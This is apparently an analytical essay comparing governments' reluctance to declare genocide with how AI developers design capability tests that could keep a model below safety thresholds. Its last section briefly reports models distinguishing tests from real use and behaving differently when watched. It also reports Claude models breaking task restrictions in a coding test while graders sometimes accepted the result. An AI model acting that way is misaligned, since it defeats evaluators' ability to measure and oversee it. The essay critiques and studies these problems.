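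The phrase "acts of genocide" is also hard to explain as caution about the facts. At various times, officials said it was meant to signal that only some of the killings were genocide, to stress that individuals were responsible, to echo the list of acts in Article II of the Genocide Convention, or to avoid accusing a country's leaders. Each explanation is plausible, but none required the phrase. If acts of genocide have occurred in a country, genocide has occurred there. In mid-June, the State Department conceded in guidance for its Africa bureau that choosing between "acts of genocide" and "genocide" had "no legal significance".

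Buchwald and Keith conclude that uncertainty about the facts does not fully explain the decisions, and that fear of the demands a finding of genocide would create also influenced officials. They do not argue that fear was the only cause, and the public documents could not prove that it was.

### A political duty more than a legal one

Officials were mostly not trying to escape a legal duty. The legal advice attached to the May memo followed the usual American view that a finding of genocide would not create one. On that view, the promise in Article I of the Genocide Convention applied only on American territory and added nothing to the Convention's specific requirements, such as passing laws against genocide and extraditing suspects.

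The White House got the same advice from Alan Kreczko, the National Security Council's legal adviser. On May 26 he emailed Steinberg that a finding of genocide would not create a legal obligation to take particular action. He disagreed with human rights groups, which had argued that a government that failed to act became an accomplice. He added that a finding would of course "increase political pressure to do something about it". New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) reported on the email, now in the Clinton Library, when it became public.

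Not everyone seems to have taken in this advice. According to the May 1 paper, the State Department's lawyers were worried about a commitment. On June 11, the day after his remark in Istanbul, Christopher read in *The Washington Post* that the treaty obliged its members to prevent and punish genocide, and he wrote a note asking a staff member, "What are our obligations under this provision?" Part of what officials feared may therefore have been a legal duty that the lawyers did not think existed.

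In 2007 the International Court of Justice read the treaty more broadly, ruling that a state must use the means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide, even beyond its borders, though how much it must do depends partly on its influence over the likely killers. The court also held that this duty begins when a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. On that reading, any American duty over Rwanda would have begun before officials could have been sure that genocide was taking place, and avoiding the word would not have postponed that duty.

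So a finding of genocide would mainly have created an expectation of action, and that was enough to make officials avoid one. In *Ending Genocide*, testimony to a US government commission, Buchwald (2021) warned against attaching automatic consequences to a finding of genocide, because policymakers would then feel pressure to decide based on whether they wanted the consequences rather than on the facts. AI developers' written policies attach consequences to a finding that a capability threshold has been crossed, so the people who apply them face this pressure more directly than Christopher did.

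### Could the delay have been honest?

One defense of the officials is that genocidal intent is very hard to prove while the killing is going on. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, gives this as the reason State Department lawyers have been reluctant to use the word "genocide".

The defense is fairly strong for Bosnia. Serb forces could have been trying to drive Muslims out of a territory without intending to destroy them as a group, which would not meet the legal definition of genocide. In January 1993 an internal memo noted the lack of clear proof of genocidal intent among Serb leaders. As of 2019, the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal had convicted people of genocide for the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica, but not for the atrocities of 1992 to 1994 that the State Department had been arguing about. A careful lawyer in 1993 could honestly have hesitated to call those atrocities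 genocide, even by the looser standard open to a government.

It works much less well for Rwanda. The Rwanda tribunal came to treat the genocide as a fact of common knowledge that prosecutors did not have to prove. In October 1994 a commission of experts reported to the United Nations (1994) that Hutu perpetrators had carried out "acts of genocide" against the Tutsi in a planned and systematic way, and that these acts constituted genocide under the treaty. The experts used Christopher's phrase, but they also drew the conclusion that American officials had avoided.

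Another defense comes from the political scientist Alan Kuperman, who has argued that early reports were confused, describing a renewed civil war more than a campaign of extermination, and that the government could not have known that a nationwide genocide was under way until about April 20. Some of the documents support this. In its first report, on April 7, the CIA predicted that the civil war might resume. A day later, Pentagon officials saw "a glimmer of hope that this crisis is waning". The American embassy closed on April 10, which ended Washington's own reporting from the ground. The few prescient sentences are also easier to pick out decades later than they were among the mass of reports that officials received every day.

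Ferroggiaro disagrees and concludes that the government did not lack knowledge of what was happening. Other Western embassies stayed open for a while and shared information, the Red Cross remained in the country, and massacres were on the front pages of major newspapers from April 8. Even if Kuperman is right, his argument does more to excuse the April 21 vote to withdraw the UN troops than the avoidance of the word "genocide". More than seven weeks passed between April 20 and Christopher's remark in Istanbul. By May 9, analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency could tell the fighting between the two armies from the organized killing of civilians. They reported that day that high-level officials were directing the violence and that the army was pursuing a genocide to destroy the Tutsi leadership.

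Perhaps the word would have made no difference. Clinton said on June 7 that humanitarian relief was "about all we can do", given American commitments in Korea, Europe, Bosnia and Haiti. The United States did not intervene after Christopher finally used the word. The historian Alison Des Forges, who spent those weeks trying to get Washington to act, told a House subcommittee in early May, "Let's not deal with the word if the word is troublesome". She called the killings genocide herself, but she cared more about saving lives than about the word.

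Buchwald and Keith think the pressure to acknowledge genocide probably helped move the US government from supporting the UN's withdrawal from Rwanda to allowing a larger force with orders to protect civilians. The Security Council approved 5,500 troops in mid-May, but the last of them did not arrive until September, long after the killing had ended. Acknowledging the genocide earlier might have started this process sooner, though nobody can show that the troops would have come any faster.

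Why officials avoided the word is a separate question from whether using it would have helped. If they avoided it because they believed it would bring pressure to act, their choice was strategic even if they overestimated that pressure.

### The signs of avoidance in each case

Bosnia and Rwanda both come close to a test in which the burden of a finding changes and the evidence stays the same.

In Rwanda, the May memo let American delegates support a UN resolution that used "genocide", while spokesmen in Washington had to say "acts of genocide". Political concerns might explain the difference, because a phrase in a UN resolution attracts less attention at home than a statement by the American government. A standard of proof could not explain it, since the facts were identical. Political concerns could also explain why the drafts of the request to Christopher became weaker between May 16 and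 May 20, just as the department's lawyers and analysts were supplying strong evidence for the original wording.

The June 10 press coverage then made avoiding the word embarrassing, and Christopher gave way within hours, though he had learned nothing decisive about Rwanda that day. New facts explain his change of position on Bosnia even less, because by June 1994 the department had been arguing over the atrocities there for two years. Buchwald and Keith think officials had by then come to see the effects of a statement as manageable and the political damage from resisting one as too great.

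Eagleburger's quick decision to allege crimes against humanity is a less reliable comparison, because either of two differences could explain his speed. The charge carried less expectation of intervention than genocide did, and it was easier to prove because it does not require an intent to destroy a group.

The evidence is most mixed on whether officials failed to investigate. They mostly had the facts but avoided concluding that these amounted to genocide. Critics accused the State Department of doing too little to build a case against Serb leaders, and Buchwald and Keith found few signs that senior officials were interested in the results. But Eagleburger had the intelligence agencies collect evidence of genocide and other crimes in Bosnia, and between October 1992 and July 1993 the government gave the UN extensive reports of atrocities. American lawyers also helped make sure that the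 tribunals for both countries could try people for genocide. People who wanted to bury the facts would not have done these things. On Rwanda, the May 1 warning shows some reluctance to call for an inquiry, but the intelligence agencies kept reporting what they found.

Bosnia only partly fits the definition of strategic non-designation. Senior officials clearly worried about the consequences of a finding of genocide, but it is still debatable whether the evidence in 1992 and 1993 supported one. In the case of Rwanda, State Department lawyers had concluded by mid-May 1994 at the latest that the evidence supported a finding of genocide.

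## What followed when governments did declare genocide

In September 2004, ten years after the Rwandan genocide, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Senate that genocide had taken place in Darfur, where the killing was still going on. He added that the finding did not require the United States to do anything new. His successors made genocide findings about ISIS, China, Myanmar and Sudan. Officials seem to have found the word easier to use once it no longer committed them to much, but this also made the significance of a finding less clear.

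In 1995, a year after avoiding the word "genocide" over Rwanda, Warren Christopher approved a memo concluding that Iraq had committed genocide against its Kurdish citizens, in particular in 1988. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch wanted several governments to sue Iraq at the International Court of Justice and had asked the State Department to encourage them quietly, but no government brought the case. The department mostly kept the finding to diplomatic channels, and Buchwald and Keith think this probably lowered the stakes for Christopher. The effect of keeping it quiet is hard to isolate, because other things had changed since 1988, when the department rejected the charge. The evidence had improved after Kurdish fighters captured large numbers of Iraqi security files in 1991, and Iraq had become an enemy, so the finding didn't endanger a friendly relationship.

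### Darfur, 2004

Rebels in Darfur, a region of western Sudan, rose against the government in early 2003. The government backed Arab militias known as the Janjaweed, who attacked non-Arab villages, often alongside regular soldiers. By August 2004 the attackers had completely destroyed more than 405 villages, and about 1.4 million people had fled their homes, 200,000 of them to Chad.

President George W. Bush had written "not on my watch" on a memo about the Clinton administration's response to Rwanda, and his officials wanted other governments to pay more attention to Darfur. They also had reasons to stay quiet, because the United States wanted Sudan's help against terrorism and was supporting talks to end a separate war in southern Sudan. But Powell was losing patience with the Sudanese government. In April 2004 the State Department took only days to approve the phrase "ethnic cleansing",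 which does not require proof of an intent to destroy a group.

The department then considered sending investigators to interview refugees. Powell's deputy, Richard Armitage, realized that sending them would create pressure to announce a conclusion, so before approving the trip he asked for a memo on what a finding of genocide would entail. The lawyers advised, as their predecessors had in 1994, that it would have no immediate legal consequences for the United States. This time officials seem to have taken in the advice, and Armitage let the investigators go. It is hard to know what he would have done if the lawyers had answered differently.

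The investigators, called the Atrocities Documentation Team, were mostly independent experts. They worked in the refugee camps of eastern Chad in July and August. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Documenting Atrocities in Darfur*, they picked a sector of a camp at random, started from a fixed point and went to every tenth dwelling, where they listed the adults and chose one at random to interview. The team interviewed 1,136 refugees this way, each with only an interviewer and a translator present.

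Of these refugees, 61% had seen a family member killed. About four-fifths had seen their village completely destroyed, and two-thirds reported bombing from the air. Roughly half said that soldiers and militiamen had attacked together, and another quarter said that soldiers had attacked alone. About a third had heard racial insults during the attack. Nearly nine in ten of the 400 refugees asked about rebels said there had been none active in or near their village before the attack, which makes it harder to explain the attacks as ordinary fighting against an insurgency.

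The sample could represent only the people who had reached Chad. The Fur are the largest non-Arab group in Darfur, but they made up 8% of those interviewed, while 46% were Zaghawa. Refugees could also describe an attack much better than the intentions of whoever had ordered it. The team had included questions meant to help reveal intent, but the department's published account of the survey referred to crimes against humanity and did not use the word "genocide".

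Officials disagreed about whether the evidence was enough to establish genocide. The department's chief lawyer thought it could support either answer: "We can justify it one way, or we can justify it the other". Pierre-Richard Prosper, the ambassador for war crimes issues, found the evidence of genocide overwhelming, though he recalled that the best evidence of intent came from outside the survey. Powell studied the material closely and discussed it at length with his advisers. A scholar who later interviewed him concluded that he used the word "genocide" because he thought it would push the UN Security Council to respond.

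If that is right, the consequences of a finding influenced Powell as they had influenced Christopher, but in the opposite direction. In the model of the judge's decision, this is the benefit B, which can lower the bar for a finding too far. Powell may still have been right. The UN commission disagreed with him in 2005, but mainly about the intentions of Sudan's central government, which is the hardest part of the question.

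Powell (2004), in *The Crisis in Darfur*, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on September 9 that the Sudanese government and the Janjaweed bore responsibility for genocide, which might still be occurring. He said little about intent except that it could be inferred from the attackers' deliberate conduct. He cited Article VIII of the Genocide Convention, which lets a state call on the UN to act, and asked for a full UN investigation. But he said that "no new action is dictated by this determination", because the United States was already doing everything it could. It had spent $211 million on aid and was working on another Security Council resolution. The Washington Times (2004) reported that there was no prospect of American troops going to Darfur, and quoted Powell as saying that little more could be done through sanctions.

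A commentary from that month, *Secretary of State Colin Powell's Genocide Determination* (2004), objected that on this reading the United States had met its duty to prevent genocide by carrying on as before. Powell in effect answered that the label mattered less than the help. He told the senators that people in Darfur desperately needed help whether one called the violence genocide, civil war or "none of the above".

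The finding did have some effects. In 2005 the United States let the Security Council refer Darfur to the International Criminal Court, a court the Bush administration generally opposed, and Buchwald and Keith attribute this at least partly to Powell's statement. The statement also helped start a large citizens' movement, and Congress became more willing to pay for peacekeepers. But China and Russia protected Sudan in the Security Council. Many foreign governments distrusted American claims after investigators failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and the Iraq war was taking up money and attention. Many of the activists who had wanted the finding were eventually disappointed. Bush did not talk about the finding as Powell had, telling reporters in 2008, "Once you label it 'genocide' you obviously have to do something about it."

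### The later findings

The table compares the Darfur finding with four later ones. It measures time from the start of the main violence because the internal discussions about China, Myanmar and Sudan are less well documented.

| Finding | Time since the violence began | What the United States was already doing | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darfur, September 2004 | 19 months | Aid, support for ceasefire monitors, UN resolutions | A UN inquiry; no American veto of the referral to the International Criminal Court; money for peacekeepers |
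| ISIS, March 2016 | 19 months from the attack on the Yezidis | Air strikes and a wider military campaign | The campaign continued much as before |
| Xinjiang, China, January 2021 | About four years from the start of mass detentions | Sanctions on officials and limits on some imports | More sanctions; a diplomatic boycott of the 2022 Winter Olympics; a law against imports made with forced labor |
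| Myanmar, March 2022 | About four and a half years from the attacks of August 2017 | Sanctions on military leaders | About $1 million for UN investigators; further sanctions within days |
| Sudan, January 2025 | 21 months | Aid, sanctions, attempts to arrange a ceasefire | Sanctions on the leader of the Rapid Support Forces and on linked companies |

The United States took military action against ISIS long before it declared genocide. In August 2014, ISIS fighters trapped about 50,000 Yezidis, members of a religious minority, on Mount Sinjar in northern Iraq. President Barack Obama warned of a "potential act of genocide" and authorized military intervention. Secretary of State John Kerry announced his finding of genocide on March 17, 2016. Since the United States was already at war with ISIS, fear of having to intervene can't explain the delay.

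Much of the argument was about Christians. ISIS had said that Yezidis must convert or be killed, but it claimed to let Christians live if they paid a tax. That made it harder to prove intent to destroy them, although Christian groups argued that the tax was a sham. In February 2016 Kerry told Congress that he had asked for a reevaluation, which suggests that his staff had not yet found genocide against Christians. On March 15 the House of Representatives passed a resolution calling ISIS's actions genocide. Kerry's finding two days later covered Yezidis, Christians and Shia Muslims. The evidence may have persuaded him, but nearly all the political pressure favored a broad finding, and he risked little by making one.

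Congress had forced the timing with a December 2015 law that gave the State Department 90 days to evaluate attacks on religious groups in the Middle East and on the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people in Myanmar. The department's report on the Rohingya, released the same day as Kerry's finding, described violence and discrimination but did not discuss whether they amounted to genocide, or even to "mass atrocities". The United States had hopes for Myanmar's newly elected government and eased sanctions on the country two months later. The evidence also differed, since ISIS had advertised its intentions and the worst attacks on the Rohingya were still to come.

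The later history of the Rohingya case is harder to explain by the evidence. In 2017 Myanmar's army drove about 700,000 Rohingya out of the country, killing and raping civilians. Secretary of State Rex Tillerson called this ethnic cleansing within months. The State Department then paid for a large survey of refugees, modeled on the one in Chad, and published the results in September 2018 without saying what crimes they showed. That autumn UN investigators found grounds to infer genocidal intent, and in December the organization that had done the survey concluded in its own legal analysis that there had been genocide.

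The United States was still not using the word "genocide" in spring 2021. The genocide scholar James Waller, interviewed for *US sees genocides against Uyghurs and Armenians but consistency elusive*, linked this to hopes of working with Myanmar's civilian government, which the army had overthrown that February. Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced a finding of genocide in March 2022, about three and a half years after the survey was published. By then a finding could no longer harm relations with a government the United States wanted to support. This comes close to a case in which only the burden of declaring genocide changed, while the evidence stayed the same, though a new American administration had also taken office and may have judged the evidence differently.

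Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the finding on Xinjiang, which concerned the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups, on his last full day in office. Blinken announced the one on Sudan with less than two weeks left in his term. An official who is about to leave can make a finding and let a successor deal with the consequences. Pompeo had spent much of his tenure putting pressure on China, so he may also have seen the finding as an advantage. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution objected that the repression in Xinjiang did not approach what people mean by genocide. Supporters pointed to evidence that China was limiting births among the Uyghurs, which the Genocide Convention lists as one of its acts and which does not require killing.

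Governments can have reasons to avoid declaring genocide that are unrelated to intervention. For decades, American presidents mostly avoided calling the Ottoman Empire's killing of Armenians during the First World War a genocide. The killing was long over, so nobody could have asked them to send troops to stop it, but they worried about relations with Turkey. President Joe Biden used the word in April 2021, when those relations were already poor.

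Blinken's finding on Sudan concerned the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that grew out of the Janjaweed and had been fighting the Sudanese army since 2023. When he announced it, the RSF had been besieging El Fasher, a city in Darfur, for about nine months. It captured the city in October 2025. The UN human rights office concluded that at least 6,000 people died in the first six days. In *Written Testimony* to a British parliamentary committee, Raymond (2026) put the possible toll for October and November at 60,000, based partly on satellite images of what looked like piles of bodies. His research group at Yale had spent two years warning of such an attack. A resident who went back found the city destroyed and largely abandoned, according to Human Rights Watch's *Sudan* (2026).

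The American finding did not protect El Fasher. Nobody can say whether the RSF would have behaved worse without it, and a new administration took over two weeks later. In September 2026, *US increases pressure on Sudan* (Morganbesser and Elimian, 2026) reported that a push for a ceasefire had stalled and Washington was trying a new approach.

In the model, a declaration averts harm because action follows it. Officials become more willing to declare genocide when they separate the finding from any duty to act, but then action may not follow, and without it the declaration averts no harm. Darfur is a partial exception, since Powell's statement led to more than he had promised. The model also leaves out the value of recognition. Buchwald, who was the State Department's ambassador for global criminal justice, recalled how much the ISIS finding had meant to victims' groups. Similarly, an AI company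 that announced a dangerous capability but had no obligation to add safeguards would give the public useful information without protecting it.

### Inquiries that ended in silence or never began

Even when declaring genocide became less burdensome, officials did not examine every atrocity. Buchwald and Keith found that the State Department rarely considered whether an atrocity was genocide unless somebody pressed it to, however grave the killing was. In some cases, staff began collecting evidence only after checking whether senior officials would be open to a finding of genocide. This saves work, but it also means that officials may never have to answer an unwelcome question.

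In 2011 war broke out in two Sudanese states, Southern Kordofan and Blue Nile. The State Department quietly paid for interviews with displaced people, again following the Darfur model, but did not publish the results. Officials feared that Sudan would block food aid or punish the communities that had taken part. They also thought the abuses were less serious than those in Darfur and doubted that another accusation would shame a government they had already accused of genocide. They shared the findings privately with UN and African Union officials. The fear of reprisals is a good reason to keep evidence confidential, and the private briefings suggest that the department was not trying to suppress it.

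After fighting began in the Central African Republic and South Sudan in 2013, State Department staff discussed seeking a finding about atrocities there but decided against it. They doubted that they could gather enough evidence. They were also learning from the ISIS case how long the process took, and after Darfur some of them thought a finding would change little. A senior official told a House subcommittee in 2014 that the department really had not "considered the question" of genocide in the Central African Republic. Outside inquiries later supported the staff's doubts. A UN commission reported that genocidal intent had not been established in the Central African Republic, and an African Union commission found no reasonable grounds to believe that genocide had occurred in South Sudan. The United States was also helping to send peacekeepers to the Central African Republic, so it is hard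 to argue that officials stayed silent to avoid acting.

### Leaving the question to courts

Britain's policy is that courts, not governments, should decide whether genocide has occurred. This keeps the decision away from ministers who might be swayed by its consequences, and it avoids findings timed to suit a departing secretary of state. But courts are slow, and some atrocities never reach one. The first conviction for genocide at Srebrenica came six years after the massacre. The policy also lets a government avoid the word until a court has ruled. Ministers can still hint at their view, as Prime Minister David Cameron did when he said there was "a very strong case" for calling the crimes of ISIS genocide. The Dutch government took a different approach after an advisory commission told it that governments could say genocide had occurred if they analyzed the evidence rigorously. In 2017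 its foreign minister said that ISIS had most likely committed genocide.

American officials have rejected the term "genocide" for Israel's war in Gaza, which began after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, and has killed tens of thousands of Palestinians. That November, Jon Finer, the deputy national security adviser, said that some of the terms critics were using had technical definitions that did not apply. In May 2024, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the administration did not believe that genocide was taking place, and pointed to the role of intent in the definition. Israel denies the charge and says it is fighting Hamas, not the Palestinian people. Amnesty International concluded in December 2024 that Israel was committing genocide, and a UN commission of inquiry reached a similar conclusion in September 2025. The International Court of Justice, in a case brought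 by South Africa, ordered Israel in January 2024 to take steps to prevent genocidal acts, but did not decide whether any had occurred.

Critics see the American position as self-interested. Conwright (2025) argues in *How American Racism Sabotaged the World's Fight Against Genocide* that American diplomats pushed for the intent requirement in the 1940s partly to keep the treaty from covering violence against Black Americans, and that the requirement now serves to excuse Israel. Moses (2023) wrote in *The Diplomacy of Genocide*, before the war, that people measure every atrocity against the Holocaust, a standard few can meet, and that governments can nearly always present killing as a matter of security. He expected powerful states and those with powerful patrons to be immune to the accusation.

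Because the United States is Israel's main arms supplier, it would face exceptionally serious consequences if it found that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. That is a reason to scrutinize its explanation for not making that finding, but the explanation could still be right. American lawyers also hesitated over intent in Bosnia and Darfur, where the United States had no ally to protect. Some of Israel's accusers also have political motives, which doesn't settle whether they are right. Declassified memos eventually showed what the lawyers had advised on Rwanda, but outsiders have nothing comparable for Gaza.

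### Acting on the risk

In 1999, the United States intervened in Kosovo without concluding, then or later, that genocide had occurred there. In March, NATO began bombing Serbian forces, which were attacking the province's ethnic Albanian majority. When reporters asked whether this was genocide, officials described the crimes they were sure of and said there was a risk of genocide. David Scheffer, the ambassador for war crimes issues, said on April 9 that there were "indicators of genocide unfolding in Kosovo". Officials stressed that the case for the bombing did not depend on a finding of genocide.

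Scheffer later wrote that the phrase ended reporters' questions about the word. It probably helped that NATO was already bombing, because nobody needed the word to get the government to act. Prosper used the same phrase about Darfur in June 2004, when no such intervention was under way. A month later, both houses of Congress passed a resolution calling the atrocities genocide and urging the administration to do the same.

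The idea has a legal basis in the International Court of Justice's 2007 ruling, in a case Bosnia brought against Serbia, that a serious risk of genocide is enough to trigger the duty to prevent it. The judges reasoned that it would be absurd for the duty to begin only once genocide had started. A state can therefore breach the duty without having been certain that genocide was coming. The court held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica, given its strong influence over the Bosnian Serb leaders, though it did not find that Serbia had itself committed genocide.

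The duty also covers risks that a state should have known about, so a government cannot avoid it by choosing not to look. But the court did not quantify "serious", and it did not give any state a right to invade another. A state that ignores a serious risk is liable for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. The United States does not accept the court's reading of the duty.

Buchwald and Keith reach a similar position on practical grounds. They want the United States to keep making genocide findings, and not to withhold one just to avoid pressure to act. But they put stopping the killing ahead of deciding whether to call it genocide, because they argue that the need to act is already clear by the time anyone is debating the word. They propose a "playbook" of possible steps, such as sanctions, peacekeeping or support for investigators. Officials would have to consider these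 steps, though not necessarily take them, as soon as they saw a serious risk of mass atrocities, and again if they were seriously considering a finding.

If a serious risk of genocide is enough to require action, a government no longer gains time by avoiding a finding of genocide. Early-warning thresholds for AI models use the same idea. The incentive to avoid a declaration remains, because someone still has to judge that the risk is serious, and a government that doesn't want to act can dispute that instead.

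By July 2023 Raymond's group had concluded that a full-scale RSF attack on the El Fasher area was likely. Raymond says he told members of the Security Council that month that they had about four months to move peacekeepers there from South Sudan, before the roads dried out and RSF trucks could use them, and that he didn't expect them to do it. Over the following years he and his colleagues briefed British officials more than two dozen times. The council sent no peacekeepers, and El Fasher fell 27 months after the July 2023 briefing.

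## How the choice of tests can keep a model below a threshold

An AI developer learns what its model can do mostly from tests, and it designs or commissions most of them itself. Its employees choose which harms to test for, which task represents each harm, how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities, which version to test, when to test it, and what score counts as a warning. The incentive not to find out what the model can do can influence any of these choices. But people who sincerely want to know have to make the same choices, often with little time and few experts.

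Outsiders learn about these choices mainly from system cards, the documents that companies publish with new models to describe how they tested them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies for the research organization SaferAI, and Anthropic got the highest score for its promises to share test results. Critics can find fewer problems at a company that publishes less, which is one reason why so many of the known problems are Anthropic's.

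### Which harms the tests cover

If a company does not test for a harm, no test score can trigger its duties for that harm. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as well as chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. Its 2025 framework no longer tracks persuasion or nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the first framework had described a Critical level at which a model could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI was hiding a dangerously persuasive model, so the dispute looks like a disagreement about how severe the harm would be.

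*Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in early 2026, argues that companies name chemical weapons in their policies but ignore them when deciding whether a model is dangerous. It quotes Anthropic's statement that the company focused mainly on biological risks "such as pandemics", and an OpenAI launch document that defined its High level by biological harm alone.

OpenAI's system card for *ChatGPT agent* treated the product as High in the "Biological and Chemical domain", but described the threshold as meaningfully helping a novice "to create severe biological harm". The threat models for Claude Opus 4 in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) also focused on biology.

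The current policies are better than the complaint suggests. Anthropic's July 2026 text names chemical weapons in both of its weapons thresholds, one for known weapons and one for novel ones, and OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities as a single category. But a footnote in Anthropic's policy limits the novel-weapons threshold, though not the known-weapons one, to weapons that could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19. A chemical weapon doesn't spread from person to person, so it is hard to see how one could qualify.

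Anthropic tests for chemical weapons, but much less than for biological ones. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, it had more than a dozen experts test the model on biology and two on chemistry. The chemistry experts looked at attacks that would cause more than 3,000 casualties. Experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, and Anthropic would have treated the ratings as a meaningful sign of novel-weapons capability if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, had given a 4. The two chemistry experts could not have met that condition by themselves. No expert in either field gave a 4, so this did not affect the result.

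Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes assessments by three chemistry experts. Two found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which corresponds to 3 on the scale, and the third gave it a 0. The median chemistry rating was therefore higher than the biology experts' median of 2, but the three chemistry experts disagreed almost as much as the scale allows. All the automated weapons tests were biological.

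One defense of this imbalance is that a pandemic could kill far more people. A commenter on the LessWrong essay added that terrorists would need industrial quantities and laboratory experience that a chatbot cannot provide, and noted that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent $30 million on its chemical weapons plant in the early 1990s. Another commenter replied that small groups could afford the equipment and that a model could probably guide a novice. Neither offered a measure of how much a model helps. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that two Claude models had knowingly given small amounts of help toward chemical weapons in some tests, but that is better evidence of their willingness to help than of their ability.

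The limited chemical testing looks more like a choice about priorities than avoidance, partly because it has helped the companies avoid few safeguards. Anthropic treats its recent models as if they had crossed the known-weapons threshold, and OpenAI activated its safeguards for ChatGPT agent. Anthropic also monitors for chemical risks and blocks some chemical weapons content. Limited chemical testing would matter more for a model that was weak in biology but useful in chemistry.

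### What the tests measure in place of the harm

Testers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use a proxy, a safer task that is supposed to track the dangerous ability. One of Anthropic's proxies measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that would get past the screening at companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 met all the grading criteria for one of ten pathogens, well short of the level that the company labels "low concern". Anthropic doubts that the score means much, because the automatic grader can reject designs that might work and accept ones that wouldn't. It plans to stop using the test even though the result made its model look safer, which is good evidence that its doubts about the test are sincere.

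The choice of test for manipulation can decide which model looks most dangerous. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compared methods of testing persuasion on 15 models. Eight of the methods gave reliable rankings, but the average correlation between those rankings was only 0.252, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It fell to 0.152 after adjusting for the models' general capability. One method ranked more capable models lower (a correlation of −0.57 with capability) because they declined the task more often. A developer that relied on this method could conclude that its most capable model was its least persuasive.

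Refusals are one reason developers test "helpful-only" versions of their models, which they train without the usual safeguards. Anthropic tested how well a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could run online influence campaigns, and the model's score fell in the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets.

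Those objections are reasonable, but the doubt helped the company here. However, Anthropic also doubted the reassuring DNA result, so it does not seem to have questioned only bad news. Whether it now builds a manipulation test with human participants will be better evidence of its motives than its use of the word "inconclusive".

### How hard the testers try

In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that differences in elicitation changed results on certain tasks that models carried out as agents much more than differences between model versions did. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, cites this finding.

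Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, describes a test in which the model had to write software to improve a weaker model's performance on a text-based task. The model's best attempt scored 0.975, above Anthropic's threshold of 0.9, but its average was below the threshold, so whether it passed depended on which score the testers used. The best attempt is more relevant if a user can try many times and recognize a success, while the average is more relevant if one failure would ruin the project.

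More elaborate testing doesn't always raise scores. In 2026 Anthropic updated a virology test to let newer models use their longer reasoning settings. Claude Mythos 5's score rose from 0.56 to 0.59, while Claude Opus 5's fell from 0.59 to 0.55. Anthropic did not consider these differences meaningful, and human experts average 0.221 on the test, so the update would not have changed the conclusion about either model.

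Pushing a model harder can also produce a misleadingly high score. Another test of Opus 4.5 involved making code run faster, and the testing software repeatedly asked the model whether it could do more. On two versions of the task that restricted which methods were allowed, this often led recent Claude models to break the restrictions, and the grader sometimes accepted the result. Anthropic dropped those two versions and kept the unrestricted one. The model achieved a 252-fold speedup on that version, against a threshold of 100, so dropping the others did not keep it below the threshold.

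Expert attention is a clearer case of limited resources. One outside biosecurity expert spent two days questioning Opus 4.5 about new biological weapons. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a week, which included at least two or three days of testing. The expert still found that the model could produce some credible ideas for enhanced threats, which earlier models had not done. Anthropic called this a preliminary warning sign and planned more tests. Such experts are scarce, but Anthropic also decides when to release its models, so it is partly responsible for the shortage of time.

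Even thorough testers can miss a capability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently when tested.

### Which version they test, and when

Human testing takes longer than automated testing, and a model keeps changing during training. Anthropic therefore ran its expert sessions and trials with human participants for Mythos Preview on an earlier version. It chose that version partly by comparing automated scores, and it judged that the released model had similar dangerous capabilities. For the automated tests, it reported the highest score any version achieved, which makes underestimating the model less likely.

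Testing an earlier version may have affected the evidence more for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the novel-weapons threshold partly because it had few original ideas, poor strategic judgment and a poor sense of how reliable its own answers were. Most of the experts' evidence came from an earlier helpful-only version. Anthropic conceded that some of these weaknesses might be more pronounced in that version than in the released model, though it had seen some of them in the released model too. Anthropic also wrote in a summary that it had run all of these evaluations on the final version, but its fuller description contradicts this.

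This probably shows a lack of time more than avoidance. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes how heavily the finding depended on labor-intensive tests. Repeating them on the final version would have delayed the release unless Anthropic had finished training it earlier.

Timing matters most when the danger comes from the developer's own use of a model. Anthropic's research thresholds cover models that could do much of its researchers' work. Such a model could change how the company builds AI before any customer uses it. To decide whether Opus 4.5 had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic surveyed 18 employees who used its coding tool heavily. Half reported that the model had at least doubled their productivity, but none thought it could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job.

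The employees could answer only because they had already been using the model for their work. If it had been over the threshold, they would have been using it before the company found out. This is hard to avoid because months of everyday work reveal things that a short test can't. A developer could reduce the problem by running basic tests before giving staff wide access, then updating the finding based on their experience.

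### What score counts

In a trial with Opus 4.5, people with PhD-level expertise wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, some with the model's help and others, the control group, with only the internet. Anthropic had said in advance that it would treat either of two results as an important signal: an average score more than twice the control group's, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18. People with the model averaged a score of 0.668, which was 1.97 times the control group's, and 5.8 critical failures.

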